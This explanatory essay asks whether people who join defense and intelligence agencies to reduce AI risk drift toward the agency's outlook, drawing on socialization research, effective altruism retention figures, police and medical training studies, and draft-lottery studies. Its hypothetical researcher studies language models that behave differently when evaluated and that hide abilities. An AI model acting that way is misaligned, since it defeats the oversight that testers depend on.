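# Do People Who Join National Security Agencies to Reduce AI Risk Come to Think Like the Agency?

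## What would it mean for a recruit's values to drift?

A safety-motivated recruit is a person who takes a government post mainly to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. Some of these recruits join national security agencies, meaning defense, intelligence or closely tied government bodies whose main task is to protect against hostile states and groups. They hope to restrain dangerous uses of AI from the inside, or to slow a race between countries to build it. The worry is that after some years they come to think like the agency.

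In a hypothetical case, a machine learning researcher joins the US Department of Defense because rivalry with China seems likely to push both countries into deploying AI systems that nobody can control. The researcher's early memos are about testing and technical talks with Chinese counterparts. Five years later, the same person briefs officials on why the United States has to win the race, and finds the old memos naive. Old friends think they have lost a good colleague to the Pentagon's way of thinking, while the researcher thinks they would agree about the race if they could read the intelligence.

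Either side could be right. The friends fear what is usually called "value drift", a lasting change in what a person cares about, or how strongly, that the person would have rejected beforehand. But that briefing could have had other causes, some of which involve no change in the researcher.

### Who joins, and why

Much of the published case for joining these agencies comes from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people who want careers with a large social benefit. Its *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised 2023) argues that the US government will probably influence how companies develop and deploy advanced AI, and that its military already looks to AI to keep a technological edge. It adds that few people in the government understand the technology, so a newcomer with the right skills could make a big difference. The group's list of aims includes reducing the risk of an AI arms race.

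To gauge how much one official can do, 80,000 Hours divided the discretionary federal budget among the roughly 12,000 senior executives and political appointees. The result was about $142 million a year each, which it treats as closer to an upper bound than an estimate. Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees it talked to could also name a large good effect they had had, though 80,000 Hours could not check their stories. More often than not, they had stopped a harmful policy, which is the kind of influence that someone who joins an agency to restrain it hopes to have.

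The shortage of expertise continues. *Building AI surge capacity* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025), which draws on interviews with practitioners, concludes that the government's AI teams are typically small and overextended, while most people with AI security skills work in companies, universities and nonprofits. Fellowships are meant to bring some of them into government. One, described in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal Government* (2026), places experts in AI and other emerging technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years.

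The career advisers are warier of defense work than of government work in general. A newer guide, 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, lists the intelligence community and the Defense Department among the relevant employers, but says that Defense carries significant potential for harm and that the group has recommended few roles there. It also warns that most colleagues in government won't prioritize AI safety, which makes it hard to keep one's own work focused on it.

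Those colleagues have priorities of their own, and newcomers learn them through organizational socialization, the process of picking up the skills, norms and outlook that make someone an accepted member. In a national security agency, that outlook includes a threat perception, which is an estimate of who is dangerous, how capable they are and what they intend. It also tends to include adversary focus, the habit of judging a technology or policy first by whether it helps or hurts a rival state. Newcomers also learn secrecy norms, the formal rules and informal expectations about what people may say, to whom, and whose knowledge counts. A recent example of the outlook is the Defense Department's January 2026 strategy, which aims for an "AI-first" fighting force and stresses the danger of moving too slowly, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank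 that itself calls the urgency appropriate.

80,000 Hours suggests that someone might first take a Defense job unrelated to AI to gain the experience that a later AI role requires. A recruit who follows this standard plan would be exposed to the agency's way of thinking for some years before having much chance to change the agency.

### Four changes that look alike

The researcher's friends can see that someone who used to argue for restraint now argues for speed. Suppose first that the researcher's values have changed. On arrival, the researcher thought a disaster in Shanghai was as bad as one in Chicago. Now the researcher would accept a somewhat higher chance of losing control of an AI system as long as the system is American. Even given the same facts, the researcher would choose differently now than on arrival.

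A change in factual beliefs can lead to the same briefing. A recruit might favor a mutual ban on AI in nuclear command systems, assuming that China would keep to it. The recruit then reads intelligence that China is secretly testing such a system, and concludes that American restraint would make a catastrophe more likely. The recruit's goals haven't changed. Their younger self would have reached the same conclusion from the same report, if it was accurate and complete.

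The condition about accuracy matters because beliefs can also change for bad reasons. Capture is a change of view produced by pressure, reward or filtered information rather than by evidence that would persuade a well-informed outsider. A recruit who reads only the alarming reports may still care about the right things but be badly wrong about the world, which is capture without value drift. Capture is hard to distinguish from learning, and checking only whether someone's values have changed isn't enough.

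An official can also act differently without having changed their mind. Suppose an official believes that a drone-targeting system needs six more months of testing but approves the schedule anyway, because a fight now would lose them their seat at the meeting where a bigger decision will be made. James Thomson, a former White House official, called this the effectiveness trap: staying silent now to keep influence for later. The job itself sometimes requires officials to set their views aside. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from November 2025, notes that all White House staff have to advance the administration's policies whatever their personal positions. Outsiders who read only the official statements would think that either person's views had changed.

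The last possibility is a change in whom the recruit means by "we". A researcher may arrive thinking of AI safety specialists everywhere, including in China, as colleagues working on a common problem. Some years later, "we" may mean the office or the American side. When old friends publish an open letter calling for a pause in military AI, the researcher may feel attacked, even while still agreeing with half of it. This can happen without any change in the researcher's moral principles or forecasts, but it probably makes those changes more likely, since people tend to give their own side's evidence the benefit of the doubt.

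Real cases will mix several kinds of change, and one kind can lead to another. An official who defends a policy for long enough may come to believe in it. The distinctions still matter because the remedies differ. Better information can correct a false belief about China, but it won't make someone who has stopped caring about people in Shanghai care again.

### When nobody has changed

An observer also needs to know what the recruit believed at the start. Support for tough policy toward China is poor evidence of drift in this group. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that many effective altruists, people who use evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good, already favor controls on exports of cutting-edge chips to China because of Chinese military interest in AI and a lack of guardrails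 on Chinese research. One Horizon fellow worked to support such controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers them. Someone who first met either fellow at the end of the placement might think the fellow got this view from the employer, when it was already common in the movement the fellow came from.

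Selection means differences that come from who applies and who is hired, before the job has any effect. One filter is the security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information. The government grants it after an investigation and can revoke it. 80,000 Hours notes that the process can take from months to more than a year, and that troubling foreign ties can make a clearance harder to get. This may keep out some of the people with the closest Chinese contacts, who may also be the most likely to favor cooperation.

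Attrition occurs when members who do not fit leave or are forced out. If ten recruits join an agency and the four most uneasy about its work resign, the remaining six are more hawkish on average than the original ten, even though nobody has changed their mind. Selection and attrition can each make it look as if an agency changes people's views.

An agency's priorities can change while a recruit's values stay the same. 80,000 Hours reports that the Biden administration expanded restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips into category-wide controls, and that in 2025 President Trump rolled back the broad controls and turned to enabling AI progress at home. A civil servant whose views stayed the same could have found that the job suited them well one year and badly the next. Similarly, someone who joined the Defense Department in 2023 to work on testing could by 2026 be doing the same work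 for a department that puts much more emphasis on speed. That recruit would have to consider whether to stay, even though their values hadn't drifted.

### How effective altruists use the term

The phrase "value drift" seems to have started in discussions of AI safety among rationalists, a community interested in better reasoning. Effective altruists borrowed it to discuss how people who commit to doing good often stop. They sometimes use it for any change in values, including improvements, and sometimes only for a loss of motivation to act altruistically. Some writers reserve "lifestyle drift" for people whose behavior slips while their values stay the same, such as a new parent who still believes in giving but gives less.

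Marisa Jurczyk, who interviewed eighteen effective altruists for an undergraduate thesis, drew a further distinction between hierarchical value drift, in which a person keeps the same values but their order changes, and transformative value drift, in which a person loses a value or gains a new one. Most safety-motivated recruits presumably arrive caring about both their country's security and global catastrophe, so hierarchical drift could happen without the agency instilling any new values. Recruits would find this hard to notice in themselves, because they could still truthfully say that preventing a catastrophe matters to them, and may not discover that it now comes second until the two goals conflict. A transformative change would be something like coming to value American dominance in AI for its own sake, having once seen it at most as a means.

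Fifteen of Jurczyk's eighteen interviewees said they would stop being effective altruists if they lost their connection to the community in some way. A move into classified work could weaken that connection, since recruits can't discuss much of their day with old friends. Only three interviewees thought they had drifted, and none of the three had left. But the sample was made up of people who had stayed. Jurczyk asked interviewees to refer people who had withdrawn, and only two of those people agreed to talk, both of them still substantially involved. Nine of the eighteen thought they were unlikely to drift in future. Jurczyk suspected that some of them were overconfident, but acknowledged that people so involved might simply be right.

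### The retention numbers

In 2018 Joey Savoie, who had then been in the effective altruism movement for about five years, tried to estimate the rate of value drift among its members. The estimate covered people Savoie had met in the first of those years who had called themselves effective altruists for at least six months and had taken some real step, such as working for one of the movement's organizations or pledging to donate. Of these 38 people, Savoie classed 16 as roughly "50% donors" and 22 as roughly "10% donors". The percentages described how large a place altruism had in their lives, not strictly how much money they gave.

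Five years on, 9 of the 16 were still around the 50% level and 8 of the 22 were still around the 10% level. So 44% of the more dedicated group and 64% of the other had drifted, 21 people in all. Most of those Savoie spoke to had once been very confident that they would stay altruistic. No single cause stood out, though life changes such as leaving university for work, moving city, marrying and having children came up often. Savoie concluded that if drift is this common, a plan to spend eight years building credentials before turning to altruistic work looks much worse. The advice to start with an unrelated job at Defense is uncomfortably similar to that plan.

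These numbers are weak evidence. They cover one person's acquaintances, and the same person judged who had drifted. With groups this small, the gap between 44% and 64% could easily be due to chance. Savoie suspected that the true rate was higher, because friendships with dedicated people are more likely to last. But "drift" here included reducing one's commitment as well as leaving. Savoie later estimated that about three quarters of those who fell from the 50% level had settled at 10%, which would mean that only about two of the 16 gave up entirely.

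Later figures vary with the method. The *EA Survey 2018 Series* put retention in the movement at roughly 60% after four to five years, but matching respondents by email address, which misses people who changed addresses, gave 16%, and extrapolating from one year of donor data gave 74%. *Retention in EA—Part III* reproduces rough estimates of five-year dropout by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, which range from 10% for people who are highly engaged and have close social ties in the movement to 40% for those who have only signed a giving pledge.

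The largest body of data is on that pledge, a lifetime promise to the nonprofit Giving What We Can to give at least 10% of income to effective charities. Only about 30% of pledgers were still recording donations on its platform five years after signing (Whitfield, 2025, *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*). Pledgers don't have to record their gifts, but surveys of those who had stopped recording found no meaningful evidence that most were still giving. In its *2025 Impact evaluation*, Giving What We Can reported that attrition was faster than it had previously estimated, though the people who stay give more over time.

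Other movements lose people too. *Retention in EA—Part III* cites a follow-up of Freedom Summer, a 1964 civil rights project whose volunteers, mostly students, faced severe violence. About twenty years later, 48% of the volunteers were active in a social movement, compared with 33% of people who had applied but withdrawn. Taking part may have deepened the volunteers' commitment, but the selection problem arises here too, because the people who withdrew may have been less committed from the start.

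All of this measures whether people remain involved in altruism, not whether they have come to think like their employer. Savoie explicitly did not count a change of cause as drift. By that rule, a researcher who joined to slow the AI race and now works sixty hours a week to win it, sincerely believing that this is best for the world, has not drifted. But an official who has stopped donating and lost touch with the movement might well count as having drifted, even if they still block reckless deployments.

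The count closest to this subject has the same gap. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* reviewed the profiles of more than 600 participants and alumni of nine AI safety and governance fellowships and found preliminarily that around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. A profile that shows where someone works doesn't show what they now think about China, or whether they thought it before they took the job.

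## How do organizations turn newcomers into insiders?

Few employers set out to change what a new colleague believes. They want someone who can do the job without much supervision, and they influence newcomers mostly through how they prepare them to do it. *Organizational socialization* (Hatmaker, Moyson and Raaphorst, 2016) describes much of this process as reducing uncertainty. Newcomers have to work out who holds power, what colleagues expect and how to fit in, while they are still learning their tasks. Whoever answers those questions has a good deal of influence over newcomers, who are usually grateful for the help.

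### Six choices an employer makes

Van Maanen and Schein (1977), two organizational researchers at MIT, set out the standard list of methods in *Toward a theory of organizational socialization*, an essay that appeared in its final form in 1979. They sorted the methods into six pairs of opposites. An organization leans one way or the other on each pair, whether or not anyone planned it.

Organizations can socialize newcomers collectively or individually. When an intelligence agency sends thirty new analysts through the same course, they have the same experiences and work out together how to cope. If a defense office hires a single machine learning specialist and puts them straight to work, that person has to cope alone.

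Socialization can also be formal or informal. Formal socialization separates newcomers from working members and gives them experiences designed for beginners. In *An Analysis of Socialization Incubators in Selected Military Commissioning Institutions*, Ward (1999) studied a strong version in the Corps of Cadets at Texas A&M University, which isolates first-year cadets from both outsiders and the rest of the Corps. Ward called this arrangement a "socialization incubator", but warned that people who choose the Corps may already favor military values when they arrive. A mid-career AI expert would experience little formal socialization. After some security briefings, they would learn mostly informally, from colleagues who sit nearby.

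Sequential socialization has a set order of steps, while random socialization has none. A case officer might have to pass a course, then work a desk job, then complete a supervised posting. An AI specialist might review a contract one week and brief a general the next. The timetable can also be fixed or variable. A military officer may know years ahead when a promotion board will meet, but a civilian waiting for a security clearance may have no idea when the answer will come, which is a reason to avoid annoying anybody in the meantime.

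In serial socialization, experienced members act as role models for newcomers who will do similar work. For example, a new missile analyst sits beside someone who has studied missiles for fifteen years. In disjunctive socialization, newcomers have no such role model. The first person an office hires to test AI systems for deception has nobody to imitate, so they are freer to define the job, but nobody can show them how to win an argument there.

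The sixth pair is investiture and divestiture, meaning whether the organization confirms the identity a newcomer arrives with or strips it away.

Van Maanen and Schein expected the combination of a set sequence, an uncertain timetable, role models and divestiture to produce a custodian, who does the job as others have always done it. They expected someone who comes in alone and informally, with no predecessor and with their identity confirmed, to be the most likely to redefine the job. Outside experts often enter in roughly this second way, which is encouraging for a recruit who hopes to change an agency.

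### Welcome and stripping away

Military basic training is a familiar example of divestiture. Recruits lose their clothes, hair and first names before they learn much about fighting. Milder forms are common in civilian life. *Divestiture in professional socialization* examines how men and women experience the process in MBA programs and whether it affects women differently. It cites researchers who think this kind of identity change is fundamental to becoming a professional.

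An expert hired for outside knowledge could be treated either way. Under investiture, the director introduces them as the person who knows how AI models fail, asks for a briefing in whatever form they like, and encourages them to keep going to research conferences. Under divestiture, the expert learns that their publications don't impress colleagues, that they now need approval to publish articles, and that colleagues give little weight to their views on China because they haven't read the intelligence. Both can easily happen in the same week, because an agency might value the expert's knowledge of neural networks but dismiss their views on arms races.

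Researchers disagree about whether divestiture or investiture does more to make people conform. Van Maanen and Schein thought divestiture did, but Gareth Jones, whose 1986 grouping of the tactics became the usual one, put investiture among the tactics that encourage conformity. He called these "institutionalized" socialization, which leads newcomers along a structured path into an existing role with the support of insiders. "Individualized" socialization leaves them to work things out themselves.

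Jones's view is reasonable. An expert whom the agency belittles will probably notice and may resist, but people are less guarded with colleagues who have welcomed them and asked for their advice. A safety-motivated recruit who expects hostility may therefore overlook the influence of friendly colleagues.

### What the surveys measured

A 2007 meta-analysis by Talya Bauer and colleagues statistically combined earlier studies covering 70 separate samples of newcomers. Newcomers who experienced more institutionalized tactics tended to understand their role better, feel more confident in doing it and be more accepted by colleagues. These outcomes were in turn associated with job satisfaction, commitment to the organization, better performance and staying in the job.

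Nearly all of these outcomes concern how well a person has settled in. None measures moral values or how dangerous the newcomer thinks a rival country is. Commitment comes closest, but people can be committed to an agency for the same reasons they applied.

Ashforth and Saks, in *Socialization tactics*, surveyed business school graduates four months and ten months into new jobs. Those who reported more institutionalized socialization were more satisfied, identified more with the organization and had fewer symptoms of stress. They also made fewer attempts to change how their job was done, and changed it less. All the data were self-reported, so the study can't establish that the tactics caused the difference. Still, it suggests that the most comfortable start may not suit someone who joins to change something.

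According to Hatmaker and colleagues, people's motivation to serve the public tends to fall after they enter public organizations, and researchers usually attribute this to newcomers' shock at finding that the work isn't what they expected. Motivation falls less where coworkers care about public values. Studies of officials in European institutions suggest that contact with other nationalities changes them, but that scholars shouldn't exaggerate the effect. These officials seem to become European in their values while staying attached to their own countries' interests. A safety researcher might likewise absorb much of the Pentagon's outlook while keeping the commitment to reducing AI risk that brought them there.

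Hatmaker and colleagues acknowledge that most studies look at formal practices such as training and mentoring, and few examine lunch conversations or the stories employees tell each other. They also say too little research follows the same people over time or looks at how newcomers change the organization while it changes them. These gaps are serious here because an expert who skips the formal training would be socialized mostly through informal contact.

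### Police recruits in Union City

*Police Socialization* (Van Maanen, 1972; journal version 1975) followed the same people over time. It reported on 136 recruits to a big-city American police department, under the pseudonym "Union City". The recruits spent twelve weeks at an academy and then six weeks on patrol with an experienced officer. Van Maanen gave them monthly questionnaires, went through the academy with one class, and spent about three months observing from the back seats of patrol cars.

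The academy was harsh. A recruit who came to class a minute late or relaxed in a chair could get a demerit and have to work an extra day. Recruits got regular support only from their classmates, on the condition that nobody informed on anyone else. They learned that the department usually noticed them only to punish them. Later, on patrol, a Union City veteran advised them to forget everything the academy had taught.

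The recruits' motivation fell quickly. The questionnaires measured separately how much recruits valued various rewards, such as a supervisor's approval, and how far they expected hard work to bring those rewards. Recruits valued the rewards about as much as before, but their belief that hard work would earn them collapsed. The one exception was personal satisfaction, which they still expected hard work to bring. Commitment to the department also fell, though it stayed above the levels other researchers had found among bank employees, hospital staff and three other occupational groups. By the sixth month, the recruits' attitudes were approaching those of officers with two years' service.

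The sergeants' ratings help to explain why. Recruits who reported high motivation on their first day tended to get better ratings from their sergeants, with a correlation of 0.36 (1 would be a perfect match). By the seventh month, officers who still believed in working especially hard tended to get worse ratings, and the correlation between motivation and ratings was −0.41. Sergeants consistently preferred officers who expressed more commitment to the department. Van Maanen summarized the recruits' eventual outlook as "lay low, don't make waves".

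Recruits leaving the force can't explain this, since only three of the 136 failed to graduate with their class and most of those missing from the later data had stopped filling in forms. The missing forms are still a weakness, because the return rate fell from 90% to 57% and the seventh-month correlation is based on only 32 officers. However, Van Maanen found few differences between the earlier answers of those who dropped out of the study and those who continued.

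The recruits came to resemble the insiders while becoming less attached to the institution. Friends who watch for growing enthusiasm for the Pentagon could therefore miss this kind of change, because someone can complain about an agency and still have picked up its habits. Part of the change was probably also learning. If hard work went unrewarded in Union City, recruits who stopped expecting a reward had more accurate expectations, as Van Maanen acknowledged. Deciding to keep quiet as a result is a further step, which a safety-motivated recruit could take without adopting the agency's view of China.

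Later police research found both change and stability in officers' attitudes. A study described in Crimbrary's *From Crime Fighting to Public Protection* (2018) interviewed new officers four times over their first four years and reported significant changes in their attitudes and beliefs. Hatmaker and colleagues summarize 2014 work by Zachary Oberfield, which found that the attitudes officers held before joining were still the best predictor of their attitudes months or years later. These findings are compatible. If every recruit's idealism fell by two points on a ten-point scale, the whole group would have become less idealistic, but the most idealistic recruit would still be the most idealistic.

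### The medical students whose idealism came back

In 1955 the sociologist Howard Becker began following students around the University of Kansas Medical School. *The Fate of Idealism in Medical School*, a 1958 article he wrote with his colleague Blanche Geer, describes how the students arrived wanting to help people. They soon found that they couldn't learn all the material, and began to concentrate on what the faculty would ask in examinations. By the time they worked on the wards, they could sound quite callous.

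Much of the medical students' callousness came from their workload. In *How I Learned What a Crock Was*, Becker (1993) describes hearing a student dismiss a talkative patient as a "crock" and spending most of the next week finding out what the word meant. The students eventually defined it as a patient with many complaints and no detectable disease. Such patients took far longer to examine than others. The students learned nothing new from them, since the faculty's only advice was to talk to them, and had no chance of curing them. The overworked students came to resent these patients partly because they wanted to learn medicine and heal the sick, and these patients helped them do neither.

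Near graduation, the students' idealism returned. They had to think about what kind of practice they wanted, and they talked again about serving patients well, in more specific and better informed terms than when they arrived. Becker and Geer concluded that the cynicism was a response to their situation as students. While only the next exam counted, their ideals were of little practical use, and they seldom voiced them.

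This makes it harder to claim that an institution has permanently changed someone. A questionnaire in the second year would have recorded a loss of idealism, but could not have shown whether the loss would last. Several later surveys have the same problem. *The loss of student idealism in the 3rd-year clinical clerkships* compared the answers of 88 students before and after a sixteen-week placement, and found them less idealistic afterward about elderly patients and people with chronic pain. *Decline of medical student idealism in the first and second year* found that the decline begins before students reach the wards. Both are evidence that training reduces idealism at least for a time, but neither followed students to the point where Becker and Geer saw it return.

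The Kansas findings also need caution because they come from one school, and what students say about their plans before graduating may not match what they do as doctors. Bloom's 1960s review, *The Sociology of Medical Education*, contrasts the Kansas research with work by a Columbia University group, done mainly at Cornell's medical school. The Kansas faculty kept students firmly subordinate, and the students "played it cool", cooperating in front of their teachers and criticizing them in private. The Columbia researchers described students whom the faculty treated as junior colleagues and who increasingly thought of themselves as doctors. Bloom thought both accounts were probably right about the schools they described.

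If so, a newcomer whom insiders keep at a distance may comply outwardly but hold something back. A newcomer whom they treat as a colleague has less reason to do this, which fits Jones's suspicion about investiture.

A known end date may also help newcomers keep their ideals. Medical students know roughly when they will finish, and their next job draws on the ideals they had set aside. A fellow on a two-year government placement is in a similar position. A permanent official has no such date and may keep putting their ideals off until they no longer hold them.

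### Two years in a defense AI office

Ellen, a hypothetical researcher, has spent four years testing whether language models behave differently when they detect an evaluation. She accepts a job in a Defense Department office that reviews AI systems before military units use them. She hopes to persuade the office to test for loss of control as well as accuracy.

The vetting affects the recruit before she starts. For nine months nobody can tell her when a decision on her clearance will come. Without being asked, she lets her correspondence with a researcher in Beijing lapse and turns down a workshop in Shanghai, because both would mean more forms. Her opinions haven't changed by her first day at work, but she has lost her best source on how Chinese researchers see the problem.

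In the first months she learns the jargon. At her old job, "risk" meant that an AI system might escape human control, but at the agency it usually means that a system might fail a unit in the field or arrive late. Colleagues send back her early memos with puzzled questions, so she starts to write about "mission risk" and gets quicker replies. At first she consciously translates, but by month five she drafts in the office's terms and has to translate back when she talks to former colleagues.

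Suppose a newcomer's mentor, a retired officer, tells her to propose a new date whenever she asks for a delay, to speak to the program manager before putting an objection in writing, and to leave one program alone because an admiral is fond of it. The first two pieces of advice will make her better at her job. The third is a local custom about what not to question. She is too new to tell the difference, especially since she hears all three from the same trusted person in the same conversation.

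Then urgent work fills her time. Eight systems a month need a review, each with a deadline. Her own project, a test for whether a model is hiding abilities, has no deadline and nobody waiting for it, so she moves it to Friday afternoons and then stops working on it. By month nine she has become impatient with engineers who come to her with vague worries, of the kind she had two years earlier, and no failure that she can reproduce. They take up an afternoon and give her nothing to put in the report, much as the crocks did to the Kansas students.

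Her first performance review, in month twelve, is excellent. Her supervisor praises her for finishing 90 of 94 reviews on time and calls her "our safety expert". The form has no space for problems she raised outside her assigned scope, and the one system she held up for extra tests counts as a late review. She draws roughly the same conclusion about effort and reward as the Union City recruits did. Her supervisor means the title sincerely, but it also limits her. Colleagues bring her anything labeled "safety" but don't think to invite her to the meetings where people decide what the systems are for.

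The friendships form more slowly. In month fifteen, a colleague tells Ellen over dinner about losing two members of a former unit to a drone attack. After that, when she considers asking for a delay, she thinks of particular soldiers who would have to wait for the equipment. She used to give too little weight to how delays affect soldiers, so the change is partly an improvement in her judgment. But she has had no similar conversation with anyone who would suffer if a system got out of control, and she sees less of the friends who worry about that, partly because she can't tell them what she does all week. When one of them publishes an essay that calls offices like hers complicit, she takes it personally.

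Two years after joining the agency, Ellen approves a system after fewer tests than she would have insisted on when she arrived. A questionnaire that week would show that her views are close to her colleagues', but not whether she now knows more about the downsides of delay, has grown used to the pace, or cares less about the risks she came to reduce.

A month later, her director asks her to draft the office's testing requirements for the next five years, with no pressing deadline. If she still has her old concern and has just been too busy to act on it, it should reappear in the draft, probably in a more modest form than she once imagined, such as a single funded test for hidden abilities. If the draft covers only accuracy and delivery times, and she doesn't notice what is missing, busyness becomes a much less plausible explanation.

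## Does service change people, or do agencies attract and keep those who already agree?

Suppose a poll finds that 70% of the AI staff at a defense agency think the United States has to win an AI race with China, compared with 40% of AI researchers elsewhere. The poll would look the same whether working at the agency had changed the employees' minds or they had all held their present views when they applied.

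A poll that finds no gap between veterans and other people doesn't settle whether service changes people either. UC Davis' *Militancy in the military* reports on a 2022 survey of 12,947 American adults, 2,255 of whom had military backgrounds. It found little evidence that service or combat makes people more willing to support or take part in political violence. That is reassuring about veterans as a group, but if the people who enlisted were unusually gentle and service hardened them, they might now look like everyone else.

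Researchers usually explain gaps between soldiers and civilians by self-selection or socialization, according to *Officers and Civilians* (Garnett et al., 2025), a study of Canada. The history of American veterans gives self-selection some plausibility. *Would You Like to Know More?* (Chatagnier and Klingler, 2023) reports that research from the Vietnam War era suggested that veterans' political attitudes were much like the public's, while more recent studies suggest that they differ. The United States stopped drafting men in 1973, so most recent veterans chose to join. If service itself caused the difference, one might expect Vietnam-era veterans to have differed from the public too. This isn't decisive, since the military, the political parties and the public all changed over the same decades.

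### A hundred recruits and no converts

The organizational psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed a general theory of this problem in *The People Make the Place* (1987). In his attraction-selection-attrition model, people apply to organizations that seem to suit them, organizations hire applicants who seem to suit the work, and those who don't fit tend to leave. Each step makes the staff more alike. Schneider thought this explained much of what people call an organization's culture, and warned that a staff of similar people may adapt badly when circumstances change.

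Attrition alone can raise the share of staff who agree with their agency. A hypothetical agency hires 100 AI specialists, 40 of whom already share its view of China. Those who don't share it find the work frustrating, so 20% of them leave each year, compared with 5% of those who do. After five years, about 31 of the people who agreed (40 × 0.95⁵) and about 20 of those who didn't (60 × 0.8⁵) remain. About 61% of the remaining staff now share the agency's view, although nobody has changed their mind. If everyone had stayed, 21 of the 60 doubters would have had to change their minds to produce the same share.

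These departure rates are invented, but it is plausible that frustrated staff leave more often. AI specialists can usually find better-paid work elsewhere, so a frustrated one has little reason to stay. People also leave for reasons unrelated to fit, such as a spouse's new job in another city or removal by a new administration, as has happened to some AI officials.

Attrition can also change people's minds. By the fifth year, many of the colleagues who would have supported a doubter have left, and doubters are outnumbered, which they weren't when they joined. Some of those who remain may then come to agree with their colleagues, or at least stop arguing.

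To separate these explanations, researchers have to question the same people before and after they join, and find out what happened to those who left. They also need a comparison group of people who never joined, since views also change with age and with the news.

### Before and after joining

Using surveys of young Americans, Jerald Bachman and colleagues found in *Distinctive Military Attitudes among U.S. Enlistees, 1976-1997* (2000) that young men entering the military were slightly more hawkish than their counterparts in civilian work. Senior officers also took more conservative and militant positions than civilians on many issues. Any estimate of how much the officers' careers changed their views has to subtract the difference that existed when they joined and account for less hawkish officers who may have left.

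The word "hawkish" also needs care, because many scholars think officers are more cautious than civilian leaders about starting a war. *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone Than Statesmen?* sets out the usual explanation, that combat has sobered officers, and a rival one, that civilian leaders can punish them for military adventures that go wrong. If the rival explanation is correct, officers might advise restraint without holding especially restrained views.

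*Differential Effects of Institutional Socialization on Value Orientations in Naval Academy Midshipmen* (Trainor, 2004) found that new midshipmen at the US Naval Academy already differed significantly from civilian high school seniors. Trainor attributed this to self-selection and to anticipatory socialization, in which people take on a group's outlook before they join it. Ellen, the hypothetical researcher, did something similar when she let her Chinese contacts lapse during the vetting. Midshipmen close to graduation had a more realistic and less idealistic view of the work than newcomers.

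In *We Make Marines*, Michael Becker (2013) surveyed 248 US Marine recruits during boot camp. Their scores for honor, courage, critical thinking and identity as Marines were higher after the Crucible, the final event of training, than before it, as the Marine Corps intends. But recruits who have just got through boot camp have good reason to feel like Marines and to say so on a questionnaire, and the scores don't measure how much of that feeling remains after a year in a desk job.

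A Canadian study published in 2000 provides better evidence of a lasting change. The psychologist Serge Guimond followed English-speaking officer cadets through a four-year program at a military university. They became more negative about French-speaking Canadians, immigrants and civilians, and came to accept beliefs that made the economic gap between English and French speakers seem legitimate. Students at civilian universities usually become more tolerant, so growing older is an unlikely explanation. The more negative view of civilians is the most relevant change for a safety-motivated recruit, whose old friends are nearly all civilians.

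Other before-and-after studies suggest that service can change people without making them fit the military stereotype in every respect. *Does universal conscription impose a civic penalty?* (Jakobsen and Serritzlew, 2026) cites research from 1957 in which US pilot cadets scored lower on authoritarianism after a year of training, and a 1972 study that found the same effect of military service in West Germany. It also cites work linking deployment to Afghanistan with lower compassion but a stronger commitment to the public interest among Danish soldiers.

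### German conscripts and their civilian peers

Young German men once had to do nine months of either military or civilian service. In *Military Training and Personality Trait Development*, Jackson, Thoemmes and colleagues (2012) tested men's personalities while they were still at school and again two years later. Those who chose the military were already less agreeable (less warm and cooperative), less prone to worry and less open to new experiences. To allow for these differences, the researchers matched 241 soldiers with 628 men in civilian service who had started out with similar personalities.

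Both groups became more agreeable, as people of that age usually do. Fradera (2012), in *Be all you can be*, reports that the increase was 0.32 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) among the civilians and 0.21 among the soldiers. That difference is small, since moving up by 0.1 standard deviations takes someone in the middle of a group past about 4% of its members. The soldiers and civilians changed in much the same way on the other traits. Some of the men took further tests over the following years, and the soldiers didn't catch up in agreeableness.

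Soldiers became more agreeable during military service, but comparing them with civilians suggests that the army slowed this change. If the researchers had studied only soldiers, they might have credited the army with making them more agreeable. Soldiers also became more conscientious, which armies tend to take credit for, but the comparison shows that this probably came from getting older.

Matching can only remove differences that the researchers measured, so an unmeasured difference between the groups could still explain the result. The civilian work may also have had its own effect. If nine months of caring for hospital patients makes men kinder, soldiers would end up less kind by comparison even if the army had not changed them. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Does The Military Make The Man*, Jackson called the personality changes small but thought they could have important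 consequences over a lifetime.

### What the draft lotteries found

A draft lottery comes closest to an experiment because chance decides which men become liable to serve. The men who become liable should therefore be much like those who don't. Some liable men avoid service and some of the others volunteer, so researchers can compare everyone in the two groups, whether or not they served. They can then estimate the effect of service itself by adjusting for the share of men who served only because the lottery made them liable.

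Argentina chose conscripts by lottery until the mid-1990s, using the last three digits of men's identity numbers. For *The Long-Term Effect of Military Conscription on Personality and Beliefs* (2020), Ertola Navajas, López Villalba and colleagues surveyed 1,133 men in 2018, at least two decades after most of them had faced the lottery. Having a draft-eligible number raised a man's chance of serving by 39 percentage points. Among men who served because of their number, conscription moved personality scores 0.34 standard deviations closer to what the researchers call a military mindset, and beliefs 0.38 closer. It raised support for compulsory military service by 17 percentage points, support for the right to bear arms by 15, and acceptance of coups against elected governments by 18. Only about 7% of the men whose numbers exempted them accepted such coups.

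These are large effects to find after so long, but the survey has weaknesses. Only 6% of the men invited completed it, although winners and losers seem to have responded at similar rates. The researchers describe conscripts as more disciplined and more authoritarian, but the differences on those two scales were small enough to be chance, and only six of the ten separate measures showed a statistically significant effect. Seven of the 18 groups of conscripts served under a military dictatorship, which could explain the result on coups. The researchers found no significant difference between these men and those who served under democracy, though a study of this size might not detect one. Men who spent two years in the navy hadn't detectably changed more than men who spent one year in the other services.

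Jakobsen and Serritzlew ran a similar study in Denmark and found very little effect. In 2015 they telephoned 1,101 men who had taken part in a draft lottery fifteen years earlier. Service had lasted nine months on average. Losing the lottery made no detectable difference to the men's attachment to their country, their willingness to serve society, their trust in other people, or their trust in parliament, the police and the military. It made them more interested in politics, by 0.17 standard deviations, and they put less emphasis on teaching children to obey, by 0.18, although the obedience result narrowly fails a stricter test that allows for the number of questions. Of the losers, 61% agreed that society works best with significant rules to prevent disorder, compared with 69% of the winners.

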